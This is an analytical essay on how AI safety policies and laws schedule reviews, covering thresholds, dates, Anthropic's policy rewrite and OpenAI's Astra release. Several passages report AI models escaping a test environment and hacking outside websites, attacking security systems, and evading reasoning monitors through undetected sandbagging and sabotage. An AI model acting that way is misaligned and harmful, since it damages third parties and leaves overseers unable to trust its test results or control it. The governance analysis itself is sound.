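A policy's wording determines whether outsiders can notice a missed review. If Anthropic published no Risk Report for seven months, anyone could see that it was late. But nobody outside the company could have told when effective compute had risen fourfold unless the company published its measurements. OpenAI's yearly review falls between these two cases, because a review that led to no changes might leave no public trace. The 2025 text was 16 months old when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming, but the text's age alone does not show whether OpenAI had missed a review.

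The wording of a threshold often makes it unclear whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR could not rule this out even with its access, so someone who has only the published definition has little chance of settling the question.

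Companies can also do more than their policies require. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when no clause requires it. Anthropic has also made commitments outside the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it set a capability trigger by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

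## What AI laws say about when to review

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could drop their multiples of effective compute by editing their own policies, but changing a review date in a statute requires a legislature to act. The European Union has an AI Act and an official code of practice for general-purpose models. California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), and New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all three places, the amount of computation used to train a model helps determine whether the rules cover it, but most reviews are scheduled by date.

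| What somebody must review or renew | Fixed interval | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU: compute threshold | None | When a change is "necessary" to reflect the state of the art |
| EU: lists of banned and high-risk uses | One year | None |
| EU: the whole AI Act | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | None |
| EU code: company's safety framework | 12 months | Grounds to think it is inadequate or that the company is not following it |
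| EU code: report on a leading model | Six months, with exceptions | Grounds to think its safety case no longer holds |
| California and New York: company's safety framework | One year | Any the company sets |
| California and New York: summaries of risk from internal use | Three months, or another schedule | None |
| California: advice on the law's definitions | One year, from 1 January 2027 | None |
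| New York: report with any recommended changes to the law | One year, from 1 January 2028 | None |
| New York: developer's disclosure statement | Two years | Change of ownership or of the information in it |

### The European compute threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in 2024.

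Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds it can argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

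The Commission must change the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The text on ai-act-law.eu gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons. The Commission can make the change by delegated act, a rule it issues under powers given to it by the legislators, without reopening the whole law. But the clause sets no date, so the threshold stays the same until someone decides that a change is necessary.

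### Why a compute definition needs its own date

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the first scheduled evaluation broad enough to cover the threshold of 10^25 operations is due five years later. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, 10^25 operations would by then produce a model that would have taken 243 times as many operations in 2024. If the threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous abilities, it should be lowered.

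Developers are also using more computation. If the largest training runs triple in size each year, they too will be 243 times as large by August 2029, and many models well behind the leaders will have passed the threshold. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Commission says, it should go up.

People have to choose between those aims, because an automatic formula can't. A capability trigger is also a poor way to start their review, because the best evidence that a threshold is too high would come from models below it, whose developers have to tell regulators less. A fixed date would start the review whether or not regulators had that evidence.

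California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, including the computation used for later fine-tuning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how easily outsiders can verify a definition, and whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply.

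The department's job is to keep the definitions at the frontier, which favours raising the number. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it set no date for considering this.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, criticises the California statute for relying on yearly recommendations to stay up to date. Such recommendations don't change the law unless legislators act on them. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and may well do so. Congress would be less likely to, because its agenda is crowded and bills can be blocked at many points.

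### The AI Act's scheduled evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the Act's timetable as it stood in spring 2026. The Commission must assess or report on:

- the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, once a year for as long as it holds its delegated powers
- the broad areas that the high-risk list covers, the transparency rules and the system of supervision, by 2 August 2028 and then every four years
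- progress on standards for energy-efficient models, on the same four-year cycle
- voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, by 2 August 2028 and then every three years
- the powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, by 2 August 2028
- the whole Act, by 2 August 2029 and then every four years
- enforcement, by 2 August 2031.

No rule lapses if a report is late. The first yearly assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. Its evidence was older, as the public consultation closed in July 2025 and the incident data ended in May 2025.

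The review also came before member states had much experience with the rules. Most of those that took part saw no need to change either list, and they repeatedly gave their lack of experience as a reason. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk rules had not begun to apply. If yearly reviews start when a law enters into force rather than when its rules start to apply, the first few will probably come too soon to show whether the law needs changing.

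In July 2026, within about two months of the scheduled report, legislators amended the Act to add two prohibitions rather than wait for the next round of review. The prohibitions apply from 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

The Act requires the Commission to review the high-risk list every year, but the Commission can remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk of harm and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. If that evidence is not yet available when a review takes place, the use should stay on the list.

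### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of developers of the most powerful models only briefly, and a voluntary code fills in the detail. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits signatories to keeping two main documents current: a Framework describing how the company manages severe risks in general, and a Model Report giving its case that the risks from one model are acceptable.

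A company must assess its Framework every 12 months from the date it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. These grounds can include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in a model's abilities. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, so reviewers have to ask whether the Framework will remain adequate until the next scheduled review.

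Companies must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and must justify. The code suggests defining these by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other measures. A company could keep a fourfold compute rule, replace it with a monthly test, or use both. If the results are worrying, the company should widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

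The company must then update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety argument has been materially weakened. Each report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would stop holding, so the company writes some of these triggers itself. This may be the code's best idea about timing, because staff must say what would change their minds before they know whether it will happen, and the AI Office can later compare events with the list.

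For a company's most capable models, there is also a date. The AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months unless:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is at least about as safe as one the company has already shown to be safe.

The first exception weakens the date as a backstop because it applies when the model has not changed, and the company usually judges whether it has. If outsiders discover a new way to misuse an unchanged model, only the "reasonable grounds" clause would require an update.

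The time allowed for a new assessment depends on what triggered it. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before customers get the changed version. If the trigger is something the company has discovered, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The company must give the AI Office access to an updated Framework or Model Report within five business days of approving it. The first Model Report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the regulator may not see the complete evidence until three weeks after release.

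Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and a company can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on timing. Both require a large frontier developer (one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year) to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review its safeguards as part of any decision to release a frontier model or use one extensively within the company.

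The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it can loosen a safeguard first and explain later. Requiring a justification still has some value because Zhu found that developers left most weakenings out of their own accounts of revisions. Neither law sets a standard for the justification, apart from a general ban on materially false or misleading statements.

Every three months, both states also require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. In California, a developer can switch to "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change. New York's rule better protects against drift in the schedule, because a company can't lengthen the interval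 alone.

That protection depends on the office having enough staff to provide it. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

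New York's disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, is the only one of these documents whose expiry has an automatic effect. A large developer must renew it every two years, when the model's ownership changes, or when the information in it changes materially, whichever comes first. Without a current statement, the company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles the emergency powers that end unless renewed, except that the lapse stops the company rather than the government. However, a company whose yearly safety review is late may be fined, but the law does not suspend its right to operate.

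New York also changed how it identifies large developers. Its 2026 amendment replaced a test based on computation with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Accountants calculate revenue every year, so the list of companies updates automatically, although inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $500 million figure. The definition of a frontier model still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. California will receive yearly advice on that number from 2027, while New York's office will first report on possible changes to its law in January 2028.

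### How a legal date moves

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

Under the proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the latest date. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, the duties in the final text start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This gives companies certainty about the start date, but the duties for stand-alone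 systems will not start before December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the Omnibus's aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. These aims concern the readiness of companies and standards bodies and are not evidence that the systems had become safer.

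Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the changes. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called them more cosmetic than real and argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only gained time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

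The high-risk duties are meant to be permanent, so this was not the review of an interim constraint. But it shows that a statutory deadline can force lawmakers to make a public decision and still be moved, since they voted to postpone it. Moving a deadline can also disrupt the reviews that depend on it. If the evaluation due by 2 August 2028 is not moved too, the Commission will have at most eight months of experience with stand-alone systems, and none with AI built into products.

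### Decisions with no date or trigger

Governments can also intervene without a timetable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that the result is licensing in practice.

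The legal tool is public, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check either the withdrawal or the return against a published framework. The 19 days could have been a prompt response to good evidence, a rushed relaxation of a justified order, or the correction of a mistake.

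Discretion of this kind lets officials act on a danger that nobody thought to write into a threshold, but it gives little protection against drift. A company under an open-ended order has a strong incentive to press for a new decision, while the public does not know when to expect one.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give federal powers over AI models a firmer legal basis. None was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so release would trigger the review. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves less to revisit.

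The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. A limit on capability growth would need a review date as well as a start date, because both the danger and the ability to measure it could change a great deal while the limit is in force.

### What dates in law secure, and what company triggers do

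Outsiders can enforce a review date set by law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, and New York can fine up to $3 million for violations after the first. These fines are small for the companies involved, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered. A legal date also still applies when measurements fail or the company would rather not know the result, and the company can't remove it in a rush before a launch.

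Companies can change their triggers faster than legislators can change laws, and can make them more specific. The Omnibus took about eight months to go from proposal to law. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would more than quadruple in that time. A company can rewrite its own policy within weeks. It can also tie a test to one ability in one unreleased model, whereas legislators must write rules for models that don't exist yet. Legal dates mostly require a report or a review, while a company trigger can require a safeguard.

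The American laws make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so a voluntary trigger becomes binding once the company publishes it. This gives companies a reason to keep their triggers vague, and they can still change the text. A developer that dropped a fourfold testing rule in January and published its reasons in February would probably comply with both states' laws.

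## What happened when dates and thresholds came due

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published accounts of what they did when one of their review rules came due. The earliest concerns a date-based rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late.

### A deadline missed by three days

In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic said staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so testing on time could have given a more misleading result than testing late. The company doubled the limit to six months so that teams would not have to rush this work, and clarified how to count the interval.

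The same account listed faults that had little to do with the deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk. One of its employees later conceded that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but said the models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter.

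Some critics accepted the change to the timetable because the old rule had apparently set a deadline for finishing tests, and nobody could know in advance how long good tests would take. A deadline for starting them is easier to meet. Others worried more that the same revision replaced a threshold of 50% success on a set of autonomy tasks with a description of the work a model could do. Defenders of this change replied that the tasks had always been placeholders.

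The episode is weak evidence against three-month reviews in general, because Anthropic could have hired more testers, or run quick checks every three months and full assessments every six. The longer interval also meant that a model could change more between tests, although the policy kept its fourfold trigger as a limit.

The date did make the failure easy to see. Staff could not have noticed an equally small delay after a fourfold rise in effective compute, because they could not measure effective compute that precisely.

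### Safeguards adopted without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it could not show that any model had crossed the threshold that required them. That threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training build weapons. Anthropic acted as a precaution because its staff could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. The safeguards included automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft.

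Anthropic later reported that it had managed this at a reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and led its 2026 rewrite, believes the filters would not have become as robust without the policy. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a public requirement gave them all a reason to cooperate.

Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why the safeguards met the standard. According to Karnofsky, when staff later discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next version of the report. Nobody had forbidden such changes, but having to justify them in writing gave some protection against loosening the safeguards in a rush.

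Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. From 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the filters than because one of a few skilled employees stole the model. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting against such employees was unrealistic in the time available.

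Anthropic's reasoning may be sound. But a company that could not meet a requirement in time would have made the same change, so the timing counts slightly against that reasoning. Anthropic published both the change and the reason for it, which let outsiders judge for themselves.

The yearly re-approval of these safeguards would have been due by about May 2026, but the February 2026 rewrite came first, so the date was never tested.

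More than nine months after the safeguards began, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high, partly because newer models kept coming out before laboratory trials of older ones had finished. Anthropic kept the safeguards anyway. Its decision to treat an unresolved result as if the threshold had been crossed mattered more here than how precisely the threshold was defined.

### The threshold for automated research

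A similar uncertainty arose over AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Those employees knew the work better than any outsider, but they were judging their own employer's model.

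Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company published a sabotage risk report for the new model that day anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, so the uncertainty had less effect on what the public learned than it might have.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new text dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a higher one, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. As GovAI notes, the company also stopped promising the full argument that the entry-level threshold would have required, although its Risk Reports may contain parts of it.

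Anthropic changed the policy because its thresholds were getting close, even if no single model prompted the decision. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it did not begin as a response to Opus 4.6, though the timing could suggest that Anthropic removed a threshold because it was about to cross it. He also saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and preferred to change the policy before that happened.

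### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so staff could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

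It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. The research organisation RAND said its strongest proposed security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was not yet possible. Karnofsky thought even somewhat lower standards would require Anthropic to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

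Karnofsky argued that this had begun to distort Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think staff had made unreasonable decisions.

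A company has less incentive to report that a model has crossed a threshold when it would lose more by acting on it. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by treating a dangerous model as safe, and that acting on the threshold would prevent this loss. If the company would lose 10 units by acting, it should act once it sees more than a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If acting means a long pause that would lose it 60 units, it should wait until the chance exceeds 60%. Test results that suggested a 30% chance would therefore lead the company to report a crossing in the first case but not in the second.

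The calculation includes only losses to the company. If a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the company, the public would want the company to act much sooner. This makes it risky to leave the decision to the company that would have to pause.

Anthropic's record partly fits the argument. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which were practical, even though the evidence was uncertain, and it abandoned the impractical safeguards before any model required them. A developer could weaken the incentive by committing to a modest first step when a result is uncertain, such as a fuller investigation or a hold on one risky activity, and reserving a long pause for stronger evidence.

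### Objections and a partial defence

GovAI reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Breaking that commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies accepting it would probably draw much less scrutiny. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

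GovAI's assessment became more favourable after a closer look. The commitment had always included an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI had already thought a real pause unlikely.

In GovAI's analysis, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the risk, whether or not that was true. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly, but thought the company could have promised more, such as board approval for the most capable models or a minimum investment in its safety goals.

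Others cared more about the promise itself. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Karnofsky replied that people should judge each revision on its merits, and that a bad rule does not become good because a company once promised to follow it. This is reasonable for one revision. But a threshold is useful partly because the company decides in advance what it will do when acting becomes expensive, and that benefit is lost if the company can reopen the decision as the expense approaches.

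### Dated reviews since the rewrite

The new policy replaced much of this with a date. Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside the policy on 24 February 2026 and its second on 14 August, 171 days later and ten days before the six-month limit. The third is not due until mid-February 2027, so the schedule has had little chance to slip.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second report described the company's models as they stood on 15 July, 30 days before publication. This was the longest gap allowed under a rule Anthropic had introduced on 8 July. The company wanted staff to have time to write a thorough report without having to add recent developments at short notice. Mowshowitz thought a month had become a long time in AI.

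The report was less reassuring than the first. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Karnofsky's argument predicts this, since the higher rating did not oblige the company to pause. But one report cannot establish that Anthropic was more candid because it faced no penalty, and the incidents were serious enough to be hard to ignore.

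The company also corrected its earlier report. Contractors who gave feedback on its models had held 133 million conversations without the bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was still happening when the February report came out, but staff had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but it raised its February rating from very low to low and said it now thought other unknown problems of this kind were more likely.

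The date ensured that Anthropic published a second assessment, but not that the first one covered the right areas. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic staff found another problem only when they searched old records after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Neither a date nor a threshold would have prompted that search.

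Outside scrutiny took longer. METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, 73 days after the report. Alongside it, METR published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. If reports came every three months, a review this slow would appear only about two and a half weeks before the next report.

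Anthropic has also set dates for safety work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what became of several.

| Due in 2026 | Task | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Analyse how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | Finished on 29 March |
| 11 May | Set a follow-up goal or announce that there would be none | Decided on 5 May not to set one |
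| 15 May | Complete the first phase of a high-security prototype | Moved the date to 30 September on 5 May, then broadly finished on time |
| 1 October | Check training and models systematically against Claude's constitution | Retired the goal on 19 October |

The prototype is a good argument for postponing work instead of cancelling it. In May, Anthropic moved the date to free staff for other security work. After early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it kept the goal. By October, staff had built test environments and planned to run some systems in isolation in the near future, although they had done little on physical security.

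The goal that Anthropic retired included a regular check of training data against Claude's constitution. Staff ran the check on a representative sample and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so they stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing. Anthropic relaxed this safeguard after gathering evidence about it, which is how an interim constraint should end. However, the check may be useful for later models even if it adds nothing for today's, and Anthropic set no date for trying it again.

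### OpenAI's Astra

Two separate events tested OpenAI's thresholds in summer 2026. In July some of its models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August another model, Astra, which had no part in the July incident, appeared to be nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

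| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced a pause in Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra activities and its largest planned training run remained on hold |
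| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Found that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the incident. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, including some training for Astra. OpenAI had also stopped the most advanced models in its research systems from running code or using tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume.

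Astra's test results led to a separate set of restrictions. A few days of tests, along with expert assessments, persuaded staff on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that any work on Astra that did not meet the new security standard would stop, and that automatic monitors would watch everything the model did as an agent. Some training and testing that met the standard continued.

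The longest hold was on large training runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI wanted both safer training systems and stronger evidence that its models would stay within their instructions. It restarted the main run after 22 days, counting from 6 August, four days before it formally found that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

By then the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Staff worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so they made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

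### Whether the trigger worked

In one reading, the threshold worked. OpenAI tightened security without waiting for certainty, and for nearly four weeks it treated Astra much as Anthropic's 2025 rule would have required. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay.

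The safeguards also improved. OpenAI reports that in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the July incident, checked whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

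A less favourable reading is that the launch shortened the review. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, then released the model two days later. A new round of attempts to break those safeguards was still under way on 1 September. At launch, the company described the round as complete, so staff had at most two days to act on the last results before the release.

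OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also discloses a weakness in one safeguard, the monitors that read Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. When told to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI took the trend seriously and was still investigating what it meant.

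This makes some of the reassuring evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as other tests suggest, but part of the difference could be misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

The release was less hasty than the two-day gap after the finding suggests, because the review had begun on 6 August. Deliberation took 28 days, close to the month that Anthropic once allowed for a full assessment. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. But the four weeks had to cover more than an assessment, since they included the new security requirements and tests of both Astra's abilities and its safeguards.

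A pass mark set in advance would have helped to decide between the two readings. OpenAI published the 91.5% refusal rate but no minimum acceptable rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company set its standard before or after seeing the result. They also cannot tell how long the threshold delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did in August, but it is much less clear whether it gave staff enough time to make a good decision in September.

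The case is also relevant to Anthropic's rewrite, because Karnofsky had not expected any leading company to slow development significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI did slow down while its competitors continued, but only partly and for weeks. Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last years.

### The rewrite with no deadline

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework and would develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the rewrite as already in progress. OpenAI gave no date for finishing it.

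OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, more than three months after it released its first Critical model. The latest public text is still OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. The company therefore released the model under a framework that it had described two weeks earlier as too narrow.

OpenAI may be taking its time over the new framework for good reasons, since it wants to involve outside organisations and needs to learn from Astra's release. But the framework also had no deadline, and no launch depended on it. In August, when a launch depended on strengthening Astra's safeguards, staff did so within four weeks.

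### Reviewing at the moment of release

A launch puts pressure on reviewers because it gives a company a strong reason to finish its safeguards and an equally strong reason to decide that they are good enough. Anthropic counted on the first effect when it made safeguards a condition of launching new models, and it still regards the filters of 2025 as a success of that approach. Mowshowitz emphasises the second, and expects companies to rationalise their decisions when they are rushing to release a model. He would demand much stronger reasons for changing a rule in response to a pending event than at other times.

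Astra shows signs of both effects. Its safeguards improved quickly, and OpenAI accepted a monitoring weakness it had not finished investigating. Moving the whole review away from the launch would remove some of the pressure to approve, but safety staff would lose their best opportunity to insist on improvements, because at launch they can withhold approval that the developer wants.

Fixed dates also put pressure on reviewers. Anthropic's three-month deadline rushed its testers in 2024, although it was not tied to a launch. An approaching date pushes people to reach some conclusion, while an approaching launch pushes them towards a particular one. A company can relieve deadline pressure with more time or more staff. More time does less to relieve launch pressure, because the reviewers would still know which answer the company wanted.

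A release review also comes too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an internal model that staff used heavily for coding and research and that the company had no plans to release. A review held only before public releases would have missed it. OpenAI tested Astra during development, so it was able to begin restricting the model four weeks before launch. Waiting until launch would have left that work under weaker security.

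A release review works best as a final check against a standard that people set before they knew the results. Someone who is not responsible for the launch should be able to declare that the model has failed. Neither of these requires a fixed date, but fixed dates are useful for reviewing the standard itself, because a company that waits for a model to expose a gap in its rules will have to decide how to fill it under pressure.

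Dates could also govern what happens after a launch. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct legitimate users more at launch than it intended in the long run. It announced plans to loosen these interim constraints, by reducing interruptions and widening access to the advanced cyber functions, before anyone had seen how they worked in public use. It gave no date or test result that would trigger the change. A review three months after launch, requiring a minimum amount of evidence on misuse, would have guarded against both leaving the constraints in place by default and loosening them too soon.

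### The limits of self-reported cases

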